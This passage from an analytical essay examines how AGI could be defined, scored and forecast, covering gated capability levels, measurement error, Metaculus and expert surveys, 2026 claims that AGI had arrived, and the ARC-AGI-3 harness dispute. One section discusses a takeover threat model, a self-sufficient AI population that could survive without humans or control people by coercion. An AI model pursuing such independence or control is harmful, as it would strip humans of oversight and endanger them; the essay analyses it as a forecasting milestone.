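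Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average is only 3 points higher, but its geometric mean is about 55%, compared with 16% for GPT-5. A difference that large is reasonable if memory is a bottleneck, but scoring by geometric mean would also give companies a strong incentive to raise their worst score slightly above zero.

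He argues for strictness on the grounds that human abilities tend to rise and fall together and that a complex system's weakest part often limits what it can do. People who reason well do tend to remember well, but a machine with an unusual mixture of abilities might still do useful general work. The second point is stronger, though a bottleneck limits a system only on tasks that need the missing ability.

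A strict rule also has to let strong results make up for weak ones at some level. Each domain score is itself an average of narrower abilities. When Fourati used a geometric mean within domains, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70% to 19%, or to 5% without weights, and its auditory score fell from 60% to nearly zero. If evaluators applied the rule to individual questions, one wrong answer would give an excellent accountant a score of zero.

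Fourati proposes averaging the results for all values of p between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. He supports this by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to the model's scores on a hard puzzle test, where two versions scored 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, since there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated tests to match. He also accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

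Averaging scores also requires a choice of weights. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) compares equal weights with weights that favour abilities thought central to human intelligence, such as reasoning and memory. A hypothetical uneven system scores 68% with equal weights and between 71% and 76% when central abilities count for more. The paper recommends publishing both figures and treating a gap of more than 10 points between them as a sign of an uneven profile. That rule would miss the paper's own example, which scores 90% on reasoning and 35% on hearing, because its two figures differ by at most 8 points.

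Gates avoid some of these choices. As Reynolds points out, putting legal and mathematical scores on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make a gain of 0.05 in one worth the same as a gain of 0.05 in the other. Averaging the scores means assuming some relative value for those gains, whereas gates only require a minimum score in each field, though somebody still has to set the minimums.

### Errors across twelve gates

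For software, AAI-4 has roughly twelve gates: nine axis thresholds, κ and the two closure tests. Suppose a system qualifies, and each gate has a 95% chance of measuring it correctly. If the errors are independent, the system has a 0.95¹², or 54%, chance of passing all twelve, so evaluators would wrongly reject it almost half the time. For the system to have a 95% chance of passing, each gate would need to be right 99.6% of the time.

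The rule is more likely to reject a system that qualifies as AGI than to accept one that doesn't. A system that should fail exactly one gate passes all twelve only if that gate gives the wrong result and the other eleven give the right one, which happens 2.8% of the time. But a company could repeat the whole set of tests until its system passed by chance. After 24 attempts, a system that should fail one gate would have about an even chance of having passed at least once. Evaluators should therefore register every attempt in advance and publish the failures.

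A fixed 95% is a simplification, because the chance of an error depends on how close the system is to the threshold. The next table assumes that measurement errors follow a bell curve and that the system exceeds every threshold by the same number of standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a measurement error).

| Margin above each threshold | Chance of passing one gate | Chance of passing all twelve |
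|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.02% |
| 1 standard error | 84% | 13% |
| 2 standard errors | 98% | 76% |
| 3 standard errors | 99.9% | 98% |

A system whose true scores exactly equalled every threshold would almost never pass. If the standard error for planning is 0.02, a system needs a true score of about 0.96 to pass reliably, so the gate is in practice much stricter than the 0.90 in Chojecki's table. He asks evaluators to publish a confidence interval for each axis but doesn't specify whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval has to clear the threshold. Requiring the lower end to do so would make the gates even stricter.

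Real errors won't be independent. If the testing software crashes or a website goes down, several scores will fall together. If all twelve gates were always right or wrong at the same time, a qualifying system would pass 95% of the time, more often than with independent errors. But shared errors also weaken the protection against false claims. With independent errors, a system that should fail six gates has about one chance in 90 million of passing. If leaked test questions can raise all its scores at once, its chance of passing is as high as the chance of a leak.

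The same error can also help a system on one gate and hurt it on another. If evaluators overestimate how well one agent works alone, the system looks better on generality but worse on sociality, because a team then seems to improve less on the solo agent. In the worst case, where no two gates are ever wrong at the same time, a qualifying system passes only 40% of the time.

Reynolds handles uncertain results well by allowing three verdicts. In his invented example, a law firm will accept serious defects in at most 3% of the legal memos drafted by an AI and reviewed by a lawyer. With 1 defective memo in 200, the upper confidence limit is 2.35%, so the evidence supports the claim that the true rate is below 3%. With 2 in 200, the upper limit is 3.11%, so the claim is unresolved. With 18 in 200, even the lower limit is above 3%, so the evidence defeats the claim.

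Evaluators could do the same for full AGI. They would call the claim supported if the system clearly passed every gate, defeated if it clearly failed at least one, and unresolved otherwise. If a qualifying system scored poorly by chance, the claim would then usually be unresolved instead of defeated, and the evaluators would know which gates needed more testing.

### The system that fails one gate

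A system whose true score on sociality is 0.69, where the threshold is 0.70, is rated AAI-3, or "baby AGI", even if it outperforms every human expert team on the other eleven gates. Better measurement wouldn't change that rating. The axis scores also don't show how good the system is, because they stop at 1, so a system a hundred times better than the expert team gets the same score as one that equals it.

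One complaint is that the cut-offs are arbitrary. Chojecki doesn't explain why the sociality threshold is 0.70 rather than 0.68, and nothing special seems to happen between them. If each of twelve gates has three equally defensible cut-offs, there are 3¹², or 531,441, equally defensible definitions of full AGI.

The problem is less serious than that number suggests. Any system that clears the highest cut-off on every gate is a full AGI by all 531,441 definitions, and any system that falls below the lowest cut-off on even one gate is a full AGI by none of them. Evaluators can therefore report the verdicts under both the most lenient and the strictest cut-offs. If the two verdicts agree, the exact cut-offs don't matter, and if they differ, the system is a borderline case.

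The other complaint is that some failures shouldn't count at all, and changing the cut-off doesn't address it. If the system scored 0.10 on memory, it couldn't keep track of a month-long project, and refusing to call it a full AGI would be sensible. But a system can fail the sociality gate because its solo work is already perfect, or the κ gate because it has nothing left to improve. Either would be a strange reason to deny that a system is generally intelligent.

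If a system must pass every gate, failing a single badly designed one is enough to disqualify it. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of a bad gate. A system with perfect scores on the other axes and 0.69 on sociality still has a composite index of 0.96. So each gate that is hard to justify as a strict requirement weakens the case for using gates. An evaluator who wanted a single verdict today would do better with a few well-tested gates, such as parity, planning and memory, and could report the other results separately.

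### The case against any single threshold

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's main goal. Besides the illusion of consensus, they describe five other traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- Bad science, because vague goals lead to claims that nobody can refute.
- Treating a choice of values as a purely technical matter.
- Adopting goals because of luck or financial incentives.
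- Using "generality" to postpone decisions about what a tool is for.
- Excluding most communities and academic disciplines from setting the goals.

They recommend specific goals, many goals instead of one, and wider participation in choosing them.

A list of numerical gates avoids the first trap fairly well, since an evaluator can show that a system scored 0.62 on planning. It avoids the others less well. Chojecki gives self-revision one and a half times the weight of memory in his index without explaining why, and that choice reflects what he thinks matters about AI. His planned tests are mostly software work, and a nurse or a teacher would probably have chosen different ones.

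Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the objection that AGI only needs a better definition. They answer that people like AGI as a goal because it gives the field one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the word has so much cultural significance that careful definitions won't stop the hype. They admit they can't rule out a definition that avoids the traps.

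The first answer applies to AGI as a goal but not as a measurement, since someone can measure whether a system passes twelve gates without wanting anyone to build one that does. The second answer is more convincing, because even if evaluators wrote "AAI-4 on version 3 of this battery, with a published κ* of 0.01", most headline writers would probably shorten it to "AGI".

If the field insists on a shared goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a good aim, but it is at least as vague as AGI, so it fits badly with their demand for specific goals.

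Instead of giving a verdict, evaluators could publish a profile that lists every result without a total. A hospital could look at the medical tasks, and a government worried about runaway progress could look at self-improvement. Chojecki moved toward this in December 2025, when he made the list of family scores the primary form of his index and the single number optional, but he kept the levels and their thresholds.

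For most decisions a profile is more useful than a verdict, because two systems that both fail AAI-4 may otherwise have little in common. But a profile can still hide a lot, since a single legal score doesn't show whether the mistakes are harmless typos or invented court cases. Evaluators should therefore also keep individual task results available for others to check.

### Why some people still need a yes or no

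Contracts, laws and forecasts about AGI eventually require somebody to turn the profile into a verdict. A contract that changes two companies' rights when one of them achieves AGI has to specify when the change happens. A law that applies to certain systems must either apply to a given system or not. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of AGI by some year needs an event whose occurrence by then can be answered yes or no.

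Blurred edges don't rule this out. Nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult, but a two-year-old is clearly a child and a forty-year-old is clearly an adult. Many countries set the voting age at 18, even though an 18-year-old is hardly different from someone a week younger. People accept this cutoff because elections need one and 18 is within the reasonable range.

But age is a single quantity, and AGI combines a dozen. A closer comparison is an army's medical examination. Recruits must have good enough eyesight, hearing and hearts, and an excellent heart doesn't make up for blindness. These gates make sense because everyone knows what the recruits are supposed to do. A different job would need different gates, since a blind person may be fit to be a lawyer.

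The need for a yes or no is therefore a good argument for thresholds, but not for using the same one for every purpose. A law about self-improving systems could use the self-revision results and ignore sociality. A programme for displaced workers could start when AI reaches parity and a competitive cost in particular occupations, even if the AI still can't run a month-long project. Full AGI would be the right trigger only if something important happened when a system passed all the gates, and Chojecki doesn't identify anything important that happens at that point.

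### A self-sufficient AI population

A rival approach is to test for a consequence. At the start of 2026, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI edited by Ajeya Cotra, called AGI a vague term and proposed a different milestone, a completely self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots, factories and power supply, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Vitalik Buterin had proposed a similar definition of AGI in 2025.

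The systems would first have to repair the power stations and buildings they depend on. They might make some extra copies of themselves by using their existing chips more efficiently, but they would eventually need new chips. They would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers with lithography machines, and build data centres and power plants. Over longer periods they would have to replace materials that ran out, invent new technology and survive events such as geomagnetic storms.

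This test needs no weights or anchors, and its threshold is less arbitrary than a score of 0.90 on planning because a small difference around it decides whether the machine population eventually dies out. If each generation replaces only 99% of itself, the population shrinks by almost two-thirds over 100 generations, while at 101% it nearly triples.

The test suits its purpose, which is to help people think about whether AI could take over the world, because AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would soon stop working too. But it isn't a complete warning sign, as the newsletter acknowledges. AI systems might gain control while people still did the physical work, perhaps under coercion.

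Unlike the other definitions, this one depends on what companies have built. An AI might be able to run a power plant through robots, but if people still run all the power plants, the population isn't self-sufficient. The newsletter presents this as an advantage because it predicts that the AI industry will automate itself within a couple of years of having the necessary abilities. Someone who expects regulation or a shortage of robots to cause a much longer delay will have a real disagreement with it about the date. The newsletter says a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

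The test's serious weakness is that nobody can run it. Evaluators would have to trace the supply chain and ask, at every stage, whether machines could continue without people, which amounts to a new list of gates for power, mining, chipmaking, construction, repair and research. The newsletter predicts an ambiguous period in which AI systems do most of the research and robots are common, but a few people still do some of the work and nobody knows whether machines could replace them.

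It is at least clear why failing any one of these gates means failing overall. Even excellent chip design can't make up for a lack of silicon, however much weight an evaluator gives to design. Chojecki's gates would need a similar explanation, and some, such as memory, have one.

The two tests can also give opposite answers. Software could pass every gate for AAI-4 without being able to repair an electrical transformer, since embodiment is optional, and it would stop working soon after the people who maintained its power supply were gone. A self-sufficient population could run mines and factories for centuries without matching a human accountant, because it would have no use for tax law.

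## How the choice of gates moves forecasts of AGI

Under a gated definition, a system counts as full AGI only once it has passed every gate, so the forecast date depends on whichever gate takes longest to pass. Two people with the same views about AI progress can give very different dates if one includes a difficult gate that the other leaves out.

### When gates fall together

Suppose a definition of AGI has four gates, and a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of passing each one by 2030. The chance of passing all four by then is 13% (0.6⁴) if the gates are independent, but 60% if passing one always means passing the rest. So two forecasters could agree on the odds for each gate and still disagree about whether AGI by 2030 is likely.

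Progress on the different gates is probably partly linked, because more computing power and better training methods tend to help with many kinds of work at once. Mertens and colleagues found that AI's success rate on text tasks that take people about 1.5 hours rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends continue, they expect 88% to 97% success on most text tasks by 2030, though only at a minimally sufficient quality. These broad gains suggest that different kinds of desk work would reach parity at around the same time. They are weaker evidence about memory, teamwork and cost. GPT-5, for example, was much better than GPT-4 at mathematics but no better at storing new memories.

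Suppose the forecaster thinks AI progress is equally likely to stay fast or slow down. Each gate has a 90% chance of being passed by 2030 if progress stays fast, and a 30% chance if it slows down. Each gate still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all four are passed is now 33%. If three were passed early, the forecaster should raise the chance for the fourth from 60% to 88%, because the first three would be evidence that progress is fast.

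Adding a gate changes an AGI forecast much only if the gate is hard to pass, and one hard gate can matter more than all the others. If a fifth gate has only a 10% chance of being passed by 2030, the chance of AGI by then can't be more than 10%, however the gates are related. A fifth gate with a 99% chance would hardly change the forecast.

### The Metaculus questions

Forecasters have used sets of gates for years. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, Anthony (2020) opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The criteria appear in an earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single system must be able to:

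- do well enough in a Turing test, and consistently enough, to earn the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
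- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. Four specialised programs sharing one menu would not qualify.

A second Metaculus question, about the first general AI system, is harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies it for a play-money prediction market. Here a single system must:

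- pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and the judges try to expose the machine;
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, when it has suitable robotic hardware;
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam-style questions;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

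Saved copies of the Metaculus pages, including one that Longterm Wiki made in March 2026, show how the median forecasts have moved. The July figures come from Metaculus' own list of questions.

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
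| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

The median forecast date for weakly general AI moved back by 16 months in 11 months, even though AI was improving quickly. The passage of time explains this shift without any growth in pessimism. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would qualify by 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance that one would by June 2030. More than a third of the probability in that forecast was on dates that had passed by late July 2026. Ruling out those dates, with no other new information, would have moved the median to about 2029, which is later than the forecasters' actual median.

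Over a longer period, the forecast dates have moved much closer. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, say that Metaculus estimates fell from 50 years away to five. Language models drafted most of that report and people checked it. The five-year figure doesn't fit the harder question, whose median date was still about eight years away in October 2025.

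The date of the easier question may now depend more on whether anyone runs the tests than on what AI can do, because some of the criteria are outdated. Nobody has held the Loebner contest since 2019, so someone would have to organise a similar one. The SAT rule is a bigger problem. Companies train their models on huge amounts of web text, which probably includes more than ten SAT exams, and a company would struggle to prove that it didn't. A system could therefore fail even if it were far better at mathematics than any student. Companies also have little reason to teach an office assistant to play Montezuma's Revenge, so they might never do it.

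The public question sets have a different problem. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years and that test questions leak into training data. A system might therefore pass by remembering the answers. The model car test has held up better because a system that has read about a finished car still has to assemble one.

Metaculus can also settle the easier question without an independent test, because it accepts a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The official date is then the day someone first publicly described the system, even if the vote comes much later.

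Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises another objection to the harder question, which is that a rigid model could pass even if it couldn't create new capabilities for itself. The market gave a 76% chance that the question is too weak, but it had only seven traders. Chojecki's self-revision and expansion tests are meant to exclude rigid models, but his scale would accept software that couldn't assemble a car. Each set of gates has requirements the other lacks, so nobody can infer from the definitions alone which set a system would pass first.

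### A panel with a median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by how professionals performed in 2025.
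- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

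The 2050 figure assumes that agreement comes before 2100, and people can easily misquote it by leaving that out. If there is an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and half of that chance falls by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. It reaches 50% in about 2057. These numbers are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

The institute's standard for skill is higher than Chojecki's, which requires only parity, but its standard for cost is much looser. If experts charge $2,000 for a job, the system could cost $10,000 and still qualify. The institute also doesn't require self-improvement. Fixing the comparison at 2025 performance is a good idea, because professionals who use AI would otherwise keep raising the standard.

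The definition the panel had in mind is less clear. A footnote in the institute's article describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best lawyer in the world is much better than a lawyer at the 90th percentile, so an expert who used the footnote's definition could reasonably have given a later date.

Forecasts are very different under a simpler definition. In October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers when they expected AGI, defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% thought that AGI already exists, and another 24% expected it within two years. A further 19% expected it in three to five years,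 so the median answer falls in that range.

The two groups of respondents are different, and the Cybernews sample is small, so the gap of about twenty years can't be attributed to the definitions alone. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI dates. They point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

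### Every task or every occupation

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from AI Impacts, which surveys researchers who have published at major AI conferences. It asks some of them about "high-level machine intelligence" and others about "full automation of labor". AI Impacts defines them as follows:

- High-level machine intelligence is AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
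- Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116.

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the survey put it 69 years later. The two questions went to different people, so no respondent had to reconcile the two forecasts.

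Wording alone could produce much of the gap. Suppose a researcher thinks machines have a 99% chance of being able to do each of 100 occupations by 2047, and that these chances are independent. If she reads "every task" loosely, as nearly everything people do, she will be almost certain of success by 2047. But if she takes "any occupation" literally, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and her median date will be later than 2047.

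The word "occupation" may also make respondents think of priests and nursery teachers. Someone could believe that a machine will be able to do everything a nursery teacher does and still doubt that parents will think it does the job better. Other respondents may be forecasting when machines will replace workers. Sarma and colleagues misread the definition this way in a RAND report, writing that full automation requires economic deployment, although AI Impacts requires only that machines "could be built". Busy survey respondents could probably make the same mistake.

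The gap is also much smaller at the early end. The 2023 respondents gave machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, only ten years later. Most of the difference is in the later dates, which depend heavily on statistical choices. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. If someone gives a 5% chance within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 35% within 50, the date at which their forecast reaches 50% lies beyond all three answers, so it depends on the curve the analyst chooses.

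AI Impacts also varies its question, asking some researchers for the year that matches a given probability and others for the probability for a given year. Sarma and colleagues say that such framing effects can move estimates by 10 to 15 years under the same definition.

AI Impacts published a fourth survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median dates were 2042 for machine intelligence and 2098 for all occupations. The gap had shrunk to 56 years, but AI Impacts still couldn't fully explain it. It received 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 of them. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on.

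The 2042 date is also eight years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050, even though its standard of "every task" is at least as demanding as the institute's 90% of non-physical tasks. A stricter definition should give a later date if the same people answer both questions consistently, but it may not when the dates come from different surveys.

### Whether anyone has forecast AAI-4

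Nobody seems to have published a forecast of the AAI-4 gates, although only preprints were searched. Borrowing a date from one of these surveys would be a mistake because none of them covers the coordination premium or the self-improvement coefficient κ, though most cover something like professional parity and cost.

A probability for AAI-4 would also mean little now, because evaluators have not built the battery or chosen κ*, and Chojecki rewrote the level in December 2025. The November gates for sociality and κ could even delay AAI-4 as AI improves, because a system whose work is already perfect fails both. A forecaster would therefore have to allow for the possibility that AI surpasses people at everything without ever reaching AAI-4.

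### How to write a question that someone can settle

A forecaster could ask: "Before 1 January 2033, will one AI system pass every November 2025 gate for AAI-4 on version 1.0 of this battery?" The date is only an example. To make the question answerable, its author would need to publish or deposit the following before anyone makes a forecast:

- A battery. An independent organisation should hold a sealed copy of the tasks, scoring rules and family boundaries, so that companies can't train on the tasks and nobody can regroup them later.
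- Anchors and thresholds. Chojecki lets both change over time, but for a forecast they must stay fixed until the deadline, along with κ* and the unit of resources.
- A price list. It should give the cost of computing, outside services and an hour of each expert's time in the prices of a named year. Otherwise, a rise in chip prices could change the answer.
- A judge. The question should name an organisation with the money to run the tests, and a replacement in case it closes. It should also state how the judge will treat a score whose margin of error includes the threshold.
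- A deadline. The tests include a 30-day project and repeated measurements of improvement, so a system that a company submits in December might not get a result until spring. The question should specify which of the two dates counts.

Whoever writes the forecasting question also has to decide how it resolves if nobody runs the tests. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone pays for a full audit before the deadline, and a 50% chance that the best system would pass it. If a missing audit counts as a "no", the chance of a "yes" is 15%, and a reader could easily conclude that AGI is unlikely. It would be better to ask separately whether the audit will take place and whether the system will pass if it does.

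Tests fixed in advance can come to look irrelevant, as Montezuma's Revenge did, and the risk grows the longer a question stays open. Morris and colleagues' "living benchmark" would stay relevant, but forecasters would have to guess which tasks the testers will add. For a question that stays open for years, it is probably better to keep the tests fixed and add a new version alongside them every year or two.

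### The case for narrower milestones

Some forecasters avoid most of these problems by choosing a narrower event. The AI Futures Project, which models AI timelines, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The group used to extrapolate from METR's time horizons, but it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Its forecasters now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. If s is the speedup, they assume that s − 1 grows exponentially. One of them estimates that s is now 2, that s − 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an s of 20. For s − 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive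 around spring 2028.

That result depends a lot on the starting point, which is hard to measure. The same forecaster treats 1.04 as a rough lower bound for the current speedup, s. From there, s − 1 must double about 8.9 times, which puts the date in early 2030. Another member of the group gives a 60% chance by January 2030. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a deliberate slowdown would make them too early.

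Narrow milestones let forecasters check and correct their predictions much sooner than a forecast for 2050 would. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so more than four-fifths of the expected increase had occurred within three weeks.

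A narrow milestone can also be more useful for planning. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their assumptions when AI can independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. If automated research would speed up everything else, governments that wait for parity in law and accounting could react too late.

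But that "if" is one of the main things people disagree about. To explore it, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate, and what would happen to society, under several hypothetical conditions. Conditional questions like these let a forecaster connect a narrow milestone to a broader one without merging them. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* similarly separates ability from use. It gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, then a 50% chance that it takes less than ten more years for AI to do half of them. A definition with an adoption gate would merge these two forecasts into a single, later date.

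The automated coder isn't easy to judge either, because no company is likely to face the choice that defines it. The share of code that AI writes is easier to count, but it measures something else. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase. Anthropic's engineers could still be indispensable if they decide what the code should do and catch the mistakes that matter.

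## Claims of 2026 that AGI has arrived, and who decides

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, both announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived, while forecasters disagreed about when it would. Neither checked a system against a published list of conditions.

### What Huang and Brockman said

Huang first made the claim in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. As Geo News (2026) reported, Fridman suggested that an AI would count as AGI if it could run a successful technology company worth over a billion dollars. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." But his example was easier than Fridman's test. R&D World describes it as an agent that creates a viral app worth a billion dollars, which soon fades away. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

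An agent like that could be AGI in Huang's sense and still be very bad at the long projects and teamwork that Chojecki's gates require. A hit app is also weak evidence of generality, because if a million agents each launched an app, a few might succeed by luck.

Huang made his second claim on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He wrote on X that "AGI has arrived," this time without defining AGI. According to The Free Press Journal, he cited four years of rapid progress in OpenAI's models and credited Nvidia's hardware. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that the post said 100,000 Nvidia chips were used in training, after Huang deleted a version that said 300,000. TechSpot (2026) complained that both declarations sounded like attempts to sell more chips. Huang has a commercial interest in the claim, but that doesn't make it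 false.

Brockman was more careful. In the spring he had said he was "70 to 80% there". At the press briefing for Astra, he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might one day trace the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide. Spyglass (2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

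He came closest to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. For him, the main question is whether a system behaves as people would expect a real AI to, by learning from its users and adapting to their needs. He considers it a detail whether the system stores its memories inside the model or on a scratchpad, so the forgetful system with the diary could qualify.

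In the same interview, Brockman predicted that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. A poll could test that prediction, but Turing invented his imitation game to avoid deciding by opinion poll whether machines can think.

Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) points out that OpenAI has two definitions of AGI. The one in its Charter is about economically valuable work, and the other is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Brockman didn't show that Astra met either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

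### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

Brockman did cite one test result, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. This is the latest of Chollet's puzzle tests, which the ARC Prize Foundation runs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that each environment is a small turn-based game without instructions. The player must learn by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is, then build a model of how the game works and plan a route to the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

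ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People can solve all the environments, though not everyone completed every level. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it.

Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

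| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two widely quoted scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scores 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Effort hardly changes the score with the Provider Adapter, and even the lowest score there is well above the best one on the Standard harness. This suggests that Astra could work out most of the games and that many of its failures came from losing track of what it had already worked out.

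### The dispute over the harness

The argument about harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to the official testing of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%. The Decoder explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI argued that benchmarks always measure a model together with its technical setup. ARC Prize replied that it left out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

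I think each side is right about a different question. A customer wants to know what a model can do with the software that comes with it, while someone comparing two companies' models wants both tested under the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels each one.

Many news reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web did so in its launch coverage, as it acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, especially since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each scored less than half a percent in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

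A harness can also hold a model back. Brockman told Stratechery that some of the instructions OpenAI's staff had written for its models during the year now make Astra perform worse. To find out what a system can do, evaluators may have to test it with less help as well as more.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize accepts this as human parity in action efficiency. But the humans were members of the public who attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about parity with professionals.

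ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. When it launched the test, ARC Prize warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, where Astra still fell well short.

ARC Prize therefore treats success on ARC-AGI-3 as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Proudfoot reads Turing's game the opposite way, with success sufficient but not necessary. Failing ARC-AGI-3 can show that a system isn't AGI by ARC Prize's definition, but showing that a system is AGI would take other evidence.

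Before Astra, critics could point to very low scores on these puzzles. Now they have to argue that the puzzles cover too little, which is a weaker but still reasonable position.

### Older tests and the Marcus-Brundage tasks

The AGI Society, which has a research journal and conference, responded four days after Huang's post. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man specified a definition, test or threshold. It compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over many decades, including Turing's game, the Coffee Test and the Employment Test.

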